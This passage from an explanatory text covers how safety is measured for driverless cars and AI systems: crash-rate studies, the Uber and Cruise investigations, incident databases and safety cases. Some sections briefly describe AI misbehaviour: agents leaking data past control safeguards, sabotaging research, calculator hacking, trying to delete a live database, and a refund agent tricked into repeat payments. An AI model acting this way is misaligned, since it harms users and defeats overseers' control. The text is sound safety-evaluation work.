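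Two injury claims are more informative than two crashes in Austin because a 92% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 25 claims. Even the top of the confidence interval, 7.2, is 71% lower than that. However, claims mostly concern crashes for which someone blames the insured driver, so they are less useful for measuring crashes in which another driver ran into a Waymo car. Some claims may also arrive years later.

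Jang's comparison of crash types doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. It covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compares the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions by type. Because researchers disagree about which crashes are serious enough to include, Jang tried several definitions and accepted only differences that appeared under all of them.

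Two differences passed this test. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes, at 23% to 46% of the human share. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes, at 19% to 56%. Driverless cars also seldom ran into the vehicle in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they did so about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

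The share of crashes belonging to each type can't show whether a fleet crashes less often, because the shares would stay the same if every type of crash doubled. A fleet that avoided left turns would also have few turning crashes without being any better at turning. Although the method can include every company, Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes.

Jang also found that tows in the federal records can be misleading. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, while in 159 the other vehicle did. Companies may tow a car with a broken sensor even if a person could have driven it home. If researchers treat every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appear to make up ten times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If they count only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remain in the driverless sample.

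How companies word their crash descriptions also matters. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the language model detected this in only seven of the descriptions. Jang therefore used the damage records for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions for their finding that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. That figure needs more caution, especially because it is based on two crashes.

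### Where the methods agree

| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for location and, for injuries, unreported crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer property claims; 92% fewer injury claims |
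| Jang | Not needed | National sample of police-reported crashes | Smaller shares of turning and single-vehicle crashes |

All three studies that measure rates find large reductions, and they find that the cars avoid the same kinds of crashes. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, a difference that chance could explain. This pattern is plausible, because a car can avoid hitting a pole but has less control over the driver behind it. A baseline that was uniformly too high would not by itself produce this pattern.

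There is strong evidence that Waymo's service has had fewer crashes than average human driving on similar streets. The size of the reduction is less certain, and the studies aren't fully independent because they all use Waymo's mileage. They also combine many versions of its software, so the total could hide a bad update. Dividing the miles by version would leave too few per version for a precise comparison.

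Crash rates are even harder to estimate for a new city. In the paper on insurance pricing, Jang used 648 Waymo crashes and 116 million miles from four cities to calculate how much weight an insurer should give a city's own record when estimating its future crash rate. The weight ranged from 12% to 46%, with the rest given to the other cities' records. An insurer setting a price for Miami would have no local record to use.

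### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) makes 15 recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) studies like these. The group that wrote it included staff of Waymo, Cruise, Swiss Re and IIHS as well as university researchers, so some of them work for companies that the studies assess. Outsiders can still use the checklist to see which choices to look for in a study.

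The recommendations begin with matching the crash definitions, units and driving conditions used for driverless cars and human drivers. When researchers can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the driverless cars look worse, as Teoh and colleagues did with their "maybe" cases. They should describe where and how the cars operated, report the uncertainty, and explain why they left out particular kinds of crash. They should be careful about using minor crashes to predict deaths, because the two can have different causes.

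One recommendation is to compare crash rates rather than miles between crashes. Companies like to quote miles between crashes, but differences in that figure are misleading. Going from 750,000 miles per crash to 1 million cuts the crash rate by 25%, while the same 250,000-mile gain from 250,000 to 500,000 cuts it by half.

To fill gaps in the data, Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with separate totals for supervised and driverless operation. They also want the agency to mark one main record for each crash and stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions. They think reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow.

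### Exposure data for chatbots and agents

Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any AI system in use. For a chatbot, the denominator could be replies, conversations or users, and these can give very different impressions. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is seriously harmful. Someone who receives 20 replies a day, or 7,300 a year, has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply in a year. A developer could also halve the rate per reply without preventing any harm by splitting each answer into two messages.

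An agent's rate of damaging mistakes per task can rise simply because its tasks get longer. If an agent makes a damaging mistake once in 10,000 actions, about 2% of its 200-action tasks will contain one, compared with about 18% of its 2,000-action tasks. It is often more useful to count opportunities for a particular harm, such as refunds issued, files deleted or emails sent outside the company.

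Williams and colleagues graded real ChatGPT conversations and found 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800. That rate includes all replies, but a model can do this only when it has a web browser and something to calculate. If one reply in 20 met those conditions, the rate among those replies would be 20 times as high, about 0.7%.

Rare failures are especially hard to count with automatic graders. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and that a grader catches every case but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. About ten of every eleven flags will then be false, and the raw count will be about 11 times the true number. People therefore need to check at least a sample of the flagged replies.

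Some harms never appear in the developer's records. A car crash usually leaves visible damage, and the company has a legal duty to report it. But someone who follows bad medical advice from an AI system may become ill days after the conversation ends, and the developer may never find out. In such cases, a low rate of harmful replies is only indirect evidence of a low rate of harm.

Chatbots also lack an obvious human baseline. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have searched the internet, phoned a nurse or done nothing. Bean and colleagues' control group provided a baseline, but only for ten written scenarios. Systems with narrower jobs are easier to compare with people. A company that uses an agent to issue refunds can compare the agent's errors per 1,000 requests with those of its staff, provided that both handle similar requests. If the agent passes difficult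 cases to staff, it may have the lower error rate even if it is worse than they are at every kind of request.

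## Accident investigations and incident reports

To prevent another crash, engineers need to know why the last one happened, and a crash rate shows only how often a system fails. Accident investigators look for the causes by reconstructing a single event from logs, video, damage and interviews. They try to identify everything that contributed, including decisions the company made months earlier, and the checks that could have exposed the problem in time. One case can prove that a failure is possible and show what would have to change to prevent it, but not how common the failure is.

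### Uber's test drive in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental software, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

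| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path into the car's lane |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Expected her to stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Expected the same |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
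| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away. Even within the limits Uber had set on its braking, the car could have stopped from 44 miles per hour in about 135 feet. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it identified the emergency, the car was only about 75 feet from her.

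Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the danger, or the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

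This design relied on a safety driver who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. Drivers' attention tends to slip as the software becomes more reliable, yet Uber rarely checked the video from the cameras it had pointed at its drivers. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew from two people to one, so nobody else was in the car to object to her using the phone.

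The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was assessing its own product, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the result. A standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

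Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. In the previous 18 months, the company's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents across all its test sites, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for it. Attentive drivers had probably kept the cars' weakness in handling these pedestrians out of the crash record by taking over in time, so the record alone could make other drivers look like the main danger.

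A scenario test with a person pushing a bicycle across the road should have caught the software's failure. Repeating the test with nobody ready to take over would have shown that the car had no adequate backup, and regular checks of the video of the driver could have caught the phone use. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

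### Cruise and the second movement

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had entered the road against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her at about 19 miles per hour. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either. But an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

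Just before the impact, the sensors that the car used to locate collisions could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly classified the collision as her hitting the side of the car. The car was designed to stay where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over, out of traffic, after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from registering this. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

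Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but it can be dangerous after the car hits someone low on the ground. A test of whether the car avoids collisions would not have revealed this danger. Engineers would have had to simulate what the car did after such a collision, and Cruise ran that simulation after the crash.

Cruise's dealings with regulators did further damage. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine them and also published the firm's report. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. In meetings with NHTSA and the California DMV, employees did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it and waited for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept officials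 in three of the day's meetings from seeing the video clearly.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it sent to NHTSA that afternoon, although the agency required it to describe what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day but did not correct the omission in its ten-day report.

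Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead them. Its lawyers had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that General Motors, Cruise's owner, was also a client, and that the report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. A company may accept such a charge partly to avoid a trial, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the results. Still, the two accounts of Cruise's intentions differ enough to show why a company shouldn't choose the only investigator of its own incident.

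California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023. The DMV complained that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Two days later Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. It later paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations.

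### How aviation gets people to report

In aviation, accident investigators are separate from both the companies and their regulator. The NTSB can therefore criticise a regulator as well as a manufacturer, which matters in cases such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It also investigates road crashes, and after the one in Tempe it criticised Arizona for letting companies test without a safety review, and NHTSA for making their safety reports voluntary. The board doesn't assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages, so witnesses and companies have less reason to treat its investigators as opponents. It publishes its recommendations but can't order anyone to follow them.

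Investigators need to learn of serious events even when the people involved don't want to report them. U.S. airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and of certain incidents, such as a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, even if nobody is hurt. European law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers to report a longer list of events, normally within 72 hours.

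Mandatory reports miss many mistakes that cause no damage. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System began collecting confidential reports of near misses from pilots, controllers and other staff.

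NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people who break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA also sends alerts and publishes what it learns, so people can see that reporting has some effect.

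Uber's system had few of these features. The company encouraged drivers to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but drivers could be fired under its policy for using a phone at the wheel. Nobody reported the driver in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award. After the crash, Uber let any employee raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

AI developers could collect reports of near misses too. If an agent tries to delete a live database and fails only because it lacks permission, no data is lost, but the same model may have that permission somewhere else. A confidential channel would help only if engineers who noticed such an attempt could report it without risking their jobs. The number of reports wouldn't measure how often near misses happen, since it would also rise as more people trusted the channel.

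### Collections of AI incidents

Few AI failures outside transport and medicine receive an official investigation. The main public collections of AI incidents depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database collects reports submitted by the public, and its editors group them by event. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, mostly news stories. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find and sort news coverage.

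| Source | Who supplies the reports | What it is best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigations | Professional investigators | Explaining one accident | Covers few events |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation staff, voluntarily | Finding hazards before an accident | Cannot give a rate |
| NHTSA crash reports | Companies, by law | Counting crashes | Companies write the descriptions, and needn't report mileage |
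| AI Incident Database | The public and editors, mostly from news | Finding new kinds of harm | Misses what journalists don't cover |
| OECD monitor | Software that searches the news | Following coverage across countries | Same as above |

Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend collecting incident reports to find out which systems tend to cause which harms. They also describe harms made up of many small ones, such as social media making millions of young people slightly more unhappy. Such reports are likely to miss this kind of harm because no single event is serious enough to report.

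### Tracking incidents like a disease

Public-health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports. Reported cases can rise because a disease is spreading, because doctors are testing more people, or because the news has made patients worry. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate similar causes of increases in the AI Incident Database. They studied 75 incidents involving self-driving cars and 296 involving deepfakes (AI-made fake images, video or audio).

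Reports of self-driving incidents arrived 170 days late on average, so the researchers estimated when incidents had happened. They then adjusted for exposure and, for deepfakes, used Google searches to adjust for public attention. They also tried to assign each month to one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to a harm that is rare and under control.

Self-driving cars allowed a check, because companies testing in California must report every collision to the state. From 2019 to early 2025, the database's monthly incident counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the state's collision counts, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months didn't help much. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond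 chance, is therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06,

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The database had no incidents at all in more than half of the months.

The adjustment for exposure was also weak. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat while the number per million miles in California fell, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues plausibly take this pattern as a sign that more driving, rather than cars becoming more dangerous, explains the number of incidents. The database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas that people were supervising, which the state's mileage doesn't cover.

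For deepfakes, the researchers had no equivalent of miles driven, so they used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight free deepfake tools. That number reflects interest in the tools but not how many fakes people made. After the adjustments, the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, while the unadjusted count didn't surge until 2023. Under the six-phase rules, the recent period counted as a common harm that was under some control, but the researchers rejected that classification because they saw no evidence that any measure had reduced the underlying risk.

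They concluded that the statistical model isn't enough on its own and that experts have to interpret such data. As a demonstration, they used the database to identify Waymo's start in California and Cruise's expansion and withdrawal. This is an easy test for people who already know the industry's history. In a better test, experts would judge a less familiar technology before seeing the official figures.

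Abraham and colleagues also want governments to require standard incident reports and to legally protect companies that disclose near misses. The protection would need limits like those in aviation, so that a company couldn't use it to excuse a false report about a serious injury.

### Do dramatic cases distort policy?

Press coverage can make a rare danger look common. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, about 100 a day. Few of those deaths received nearly as much attention as the one involving Uber's self-driving test car. Stopping a service after one terrible crash could lead to more deaths if the service is safer than human driving. Incident collections can add to the distortion. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported it as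 the finding of a "study".

Yet waiting for enough accidents to calculate a reliable rate could mean many more victims. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a fault in its software could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. Even if they had all run the faulty software for that whole distance, the chance of no such collision would have been between 61% and 95%. At the lower rate, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of even one, which is more than Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

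Investigators can learn more from a single software failure than from a single human mistake. One driver watching television at the wheel is little evidence of how other people drive, but all 950 recalled Cruise cars had the same fault. This justifies acting on one case when investigators have found a cause that other cars share, but not stopping companies whose systems work differently, unless those systems have the same weakness. California's suspension of Cruise was easier to defend than a ban on all driverless cars would have been, especially since the DMV said the company had withheld information.

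Dramatic cases don't always lead to excessive rules. Twenty months after the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that Arizona still had no process to review the safety of test cars before they went on its roads.

A regulator can reduce the risk of overreacting by using the case to decide what to look for in existing records. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports that the agency examined 2,759 reports from Cruise and that 1,113 of them involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision, and three caused injuries. In all five collisions the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian, so a review limited to its driving before impact would have missed the fault that caused the dragging.

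## Safety cases: joining the evidence into one argument

A company preparing to release an AI system may have benchmark scores, results from a silent trial, a crash rate from another city and a report on its worst accident. Each covers a different part of the system's safety, and someone has to decide whether together they show that the system is safe enough to release. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision as a structured argument that others can check.

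### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim that the system is acceptably safe within stated operating conditions. The writers divide this into sub-claims that together would make it true, and keep dividing until evidence can support each one directly. They also explain why the evidence supports the claim. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, says that claims need evidence and that "evidence without a claim is simply trivia." Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with test reports at the bottom. A careful case also records doubts about each claim. Safety engineers use the term *defeater* for a doubt that would undermine the argument if it proved correct.

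Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to decide refund requests by itself. The agent would handle about 20,000 written requests a month, in English, from customers with accounts, using one version of the model with fixed instructions. The top claim is that, under these operating conditions, wrongful refunds will cost the shop no more than $10,000 a month.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
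|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly approves at most 1% of requests | In a silent trial on 5,000 real requests, it wrongly approved 30; the 95% upper limit is about 0.8% | Customers were dealing with staff, so nobody was trying to trick the agent |
| The agent cannot pay more than $50 without a person's approval | The payment system enforces the limit, and refused all 1,000 larger payments that testers attempted | A later software update could remove the limit |
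| The shop would notice a rise in errors | Staff check 500 random decisions a week and can switch the agent off | Staff may check less carefully over time |

The argument multiplies the first two sub-claims by the number of requests: 20,000 requests × 1% × $50 = $10,000. The spending limit is the more reliable of the two sub-claims because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it would hold even if a customer talked the agent into approving a $5,000 refund.

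Suppose a tester finds that a customer can get a second refund for the same order by opening a new chat. All three sub-claims may still be true. Every payment is still $50 or less, and the agent made few mistakes in the silent trial. But the top claim no longer follows, because the calculation assumed one payment per order and an ordinary number of requests. If 500 customers learned the trick and each used it five times a month, the shop could lose up to $125,000 a month. The silent trial couldn't have revealed this, because staff who could see earlier refunds were making the real payments.

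To repair the case, the shop needs to make the payment system refuse repeat refunds, have testers try to get around the new rule, and revise the argument. Another 5,000 silent decisions wouldn't fix the problem. The top claim also leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because those refusals cost the shop nothing in this calculation. Protecting those customers would require a separate claim.

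### Reactors, oil platforms and reasonable precautions

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Offshore oil companies had to adopt them after the Piper Alpha disaster. On July 6, 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, thought many existing rules imposed particular solutions instead of setting objectives. He recommended that each operator explain to the regulator how it controlled the dangers on its own platform. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator could not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case.

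No platform or reactor is free of risk, so a safety case needs a test for when a risk is low enough. British practice is to make it *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The principle comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

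Suppose a new valve would halve a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people. Over 25 years it would prevent 20 × 0.0001 × 25 = 0.05 deaths on average. If the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a valve that costs £300,000. Under ALARP the company may well have to fit it, because a cost of three times the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate.

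The Health and Safety Executive also applies outer limits. It generally treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it, and a risk below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable.

An AI developer that followed ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") would have to explain why it had left out any safeguard it could have added, even if it had shown that the new model was no worse than the last one. Justifying an omission is harder for AI, because it requires an estimate of how much risk the safeguard would remove, and for new kinds of harm that estimate may be little better than a guess.

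### The UN rules for automated driving

The safety case is now part of international vehicle regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. The rules cover systems that do all the driving within their operating conditions, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over.

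Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares the two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30, Regulation 185 will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

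Both versions require the manufacturer to run a *safety management system*, the procedures and responsibilities by which it controls risk from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors check this system. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and write a safety case. After release, it must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. Each vehicle needs a recorder for safety data. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

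The main standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than the human average used in most crash studies. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

The rules are flexible partly because they have to work for both a car that drives itself only on motorways and a taxi in a crowded city, and for countries with different systems of approval. With a fixed set of track tests, manufacturers could also tune their software to pass. Regulators also had no good number to use as a standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist".

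Without a pass mark, much depends on the assessors. They examine the manufacturer's management system, judge whether its simulator is credible and review the safety case, and they may run their own tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs on what they must verify. The manufacturer must describe how it found its test scenarios, which must include normal driving, emergencies and system failures. It must also state how it measures coverage of the operating conditions and its target for that coverage. Assessors then check whether the simulated, track and road results together support the claims. For example, a car approved only for dry streets would need tests of what it does when rain starts halfway through a trip.

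Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in claiming that miles driven are no longer evidence, since road tests are one of the three required kinds of evidence. But its basic point is sound, because 10 million easy miles would not provide the evidence about emergencies that a safety case might need.

The rules do contain some specific requirements. According to the Alliance, the draft said that after a collision a vehicle should stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. That would have ruled out the Cruise car's second movement in San Francisco. The Alliance objected that in many parts of the United States an agent may not arrive quickly.

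The Alliance's larger complaints were about vagueness, since the draft requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations but does not specify how many scenarios are enough. It also argued that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. The Alliance still supported adoption, but it opposed review before release in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, drew the opposite conclusion from the American system, warning that without independent assessment a safety case could become a documentation exercise, with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle was safe enough.

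Both organisations wanted a measurable definition of a competent and careful driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, which allows either a comparison with a model of a driver or an assessment of particular behaviours. The explanation would make the manufacturer's choice visible, but one company could still choose an easier standard than another. California's permit rules, which also require a safety case, similarly leave "unreasonable risk" undefined.

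### Adapting the form to frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have to make a similar argument, but they have no equivalent of a competent driver to compare a model with. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests these models, has promoted safety cases for them. Its researchers helped to write several of the templates and sketches listed in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Most of these set out the argument for an imaginary model.

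The simplest argument is that a model can't cause serious harm. Goemans and colleagues (2024) apply it to cyberattacks in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. The developer first lists the ways a model could help an attacker, such as guiding a beginner through breaking into a company's network. For each one, testers design tasks that stand in for the real attack, decide which tools the model may use and record how well it does. If the model fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it couldn't give dangerous help with the attack. A critic can challenge any step, for example by arguing that the list may omit a kind of attack or that the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The argument no longer holds once a new model can do the tasks.

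A more capable model needs a different argument. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might leak secret data. A red team builds versions of the model that deliberately try to leak data from a copy of the company's systems, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them. The case doesn't require proof that the agent is trustworthy, but it does depend on three claims: that the red team made full use of the model's abilities, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the tests. The refund agent's spending limit is a simple safeguard of this kind.

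*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) addresses the harder question of how a developer could argue that an agent would not sabotage research even if it could. Under this proposal, the developer trains the agent through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The developer would then have to show that the agent had learned to debate well, that success in these debates makes a system mostly honest, that the agent would stay honest in use, and that its work could tolerate some errors. The paper sets out the research this argument still needs, so it is closer to a research plan than to a case for releasing a system.

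Some developers now apply safety cases to real models. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework calls for a safety case review before releasing a model that has reached one of its dangerous-capability levels. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. The report combined evidence about the model's goals with limits on what it could do unnoticed, and examined specific dangers such as undermining safety research. Anthropic has since published further risk reports, one of which METR reviewed in October 2026.

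*Clear, Compelling Arguments* emphasises that a traditional safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of use. An AI developer who starts writing the case after training can still add monitors and spending limits, but may discover too late that the argument needed a different training method or a record that nobody kept.

### Arguments written after the decision

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. The safety case should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, which probably caused the fire.

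Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the *Nimrod Review* (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to support that assumption. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

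AI companies face the same temptation, especially when they have announced a release date. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety case format itself encourages bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe.

A company can build that advice into the process by having a separate team write the best case against release. The team that wrote the safety case must then answer each objection in writing before anyone decides whether to release the system. For the refund agent, the opposing team would try to get as much money out of the shop as possible, and would have a good chance of finding the repeat-refund trick. The company can also set its acceptance criteria before the results arrive.

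Independent review helps only if the reviewers do more than QinetiQ did. They need the raw test results, enough time and expertise to examine them, and the power to reject the case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants the UN rules to allow reviewers from a separate part of the manufacturer's organisation. Such reviewers would know the system well and have easier access to secret data, but their employer would still have a stake in their decision. For a system that could kill bystanders, an outside reviewer seems worth the extra trouble.

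Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with the people who operate the equipment doing more of the work of producing them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

### How much confidence the argument deserves

A long safety case can look stronger than it is. Suppose the top claim needs five sub-claims, and the evidence gives 95% confidence in each. If doubts about them are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. A reader who sees five well-supported sub-claims may not realise that the chance of at least one being wrong could be as high as one in four. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the writers forgot a sixth sub-claim, as the online shop did with repeat refunds.

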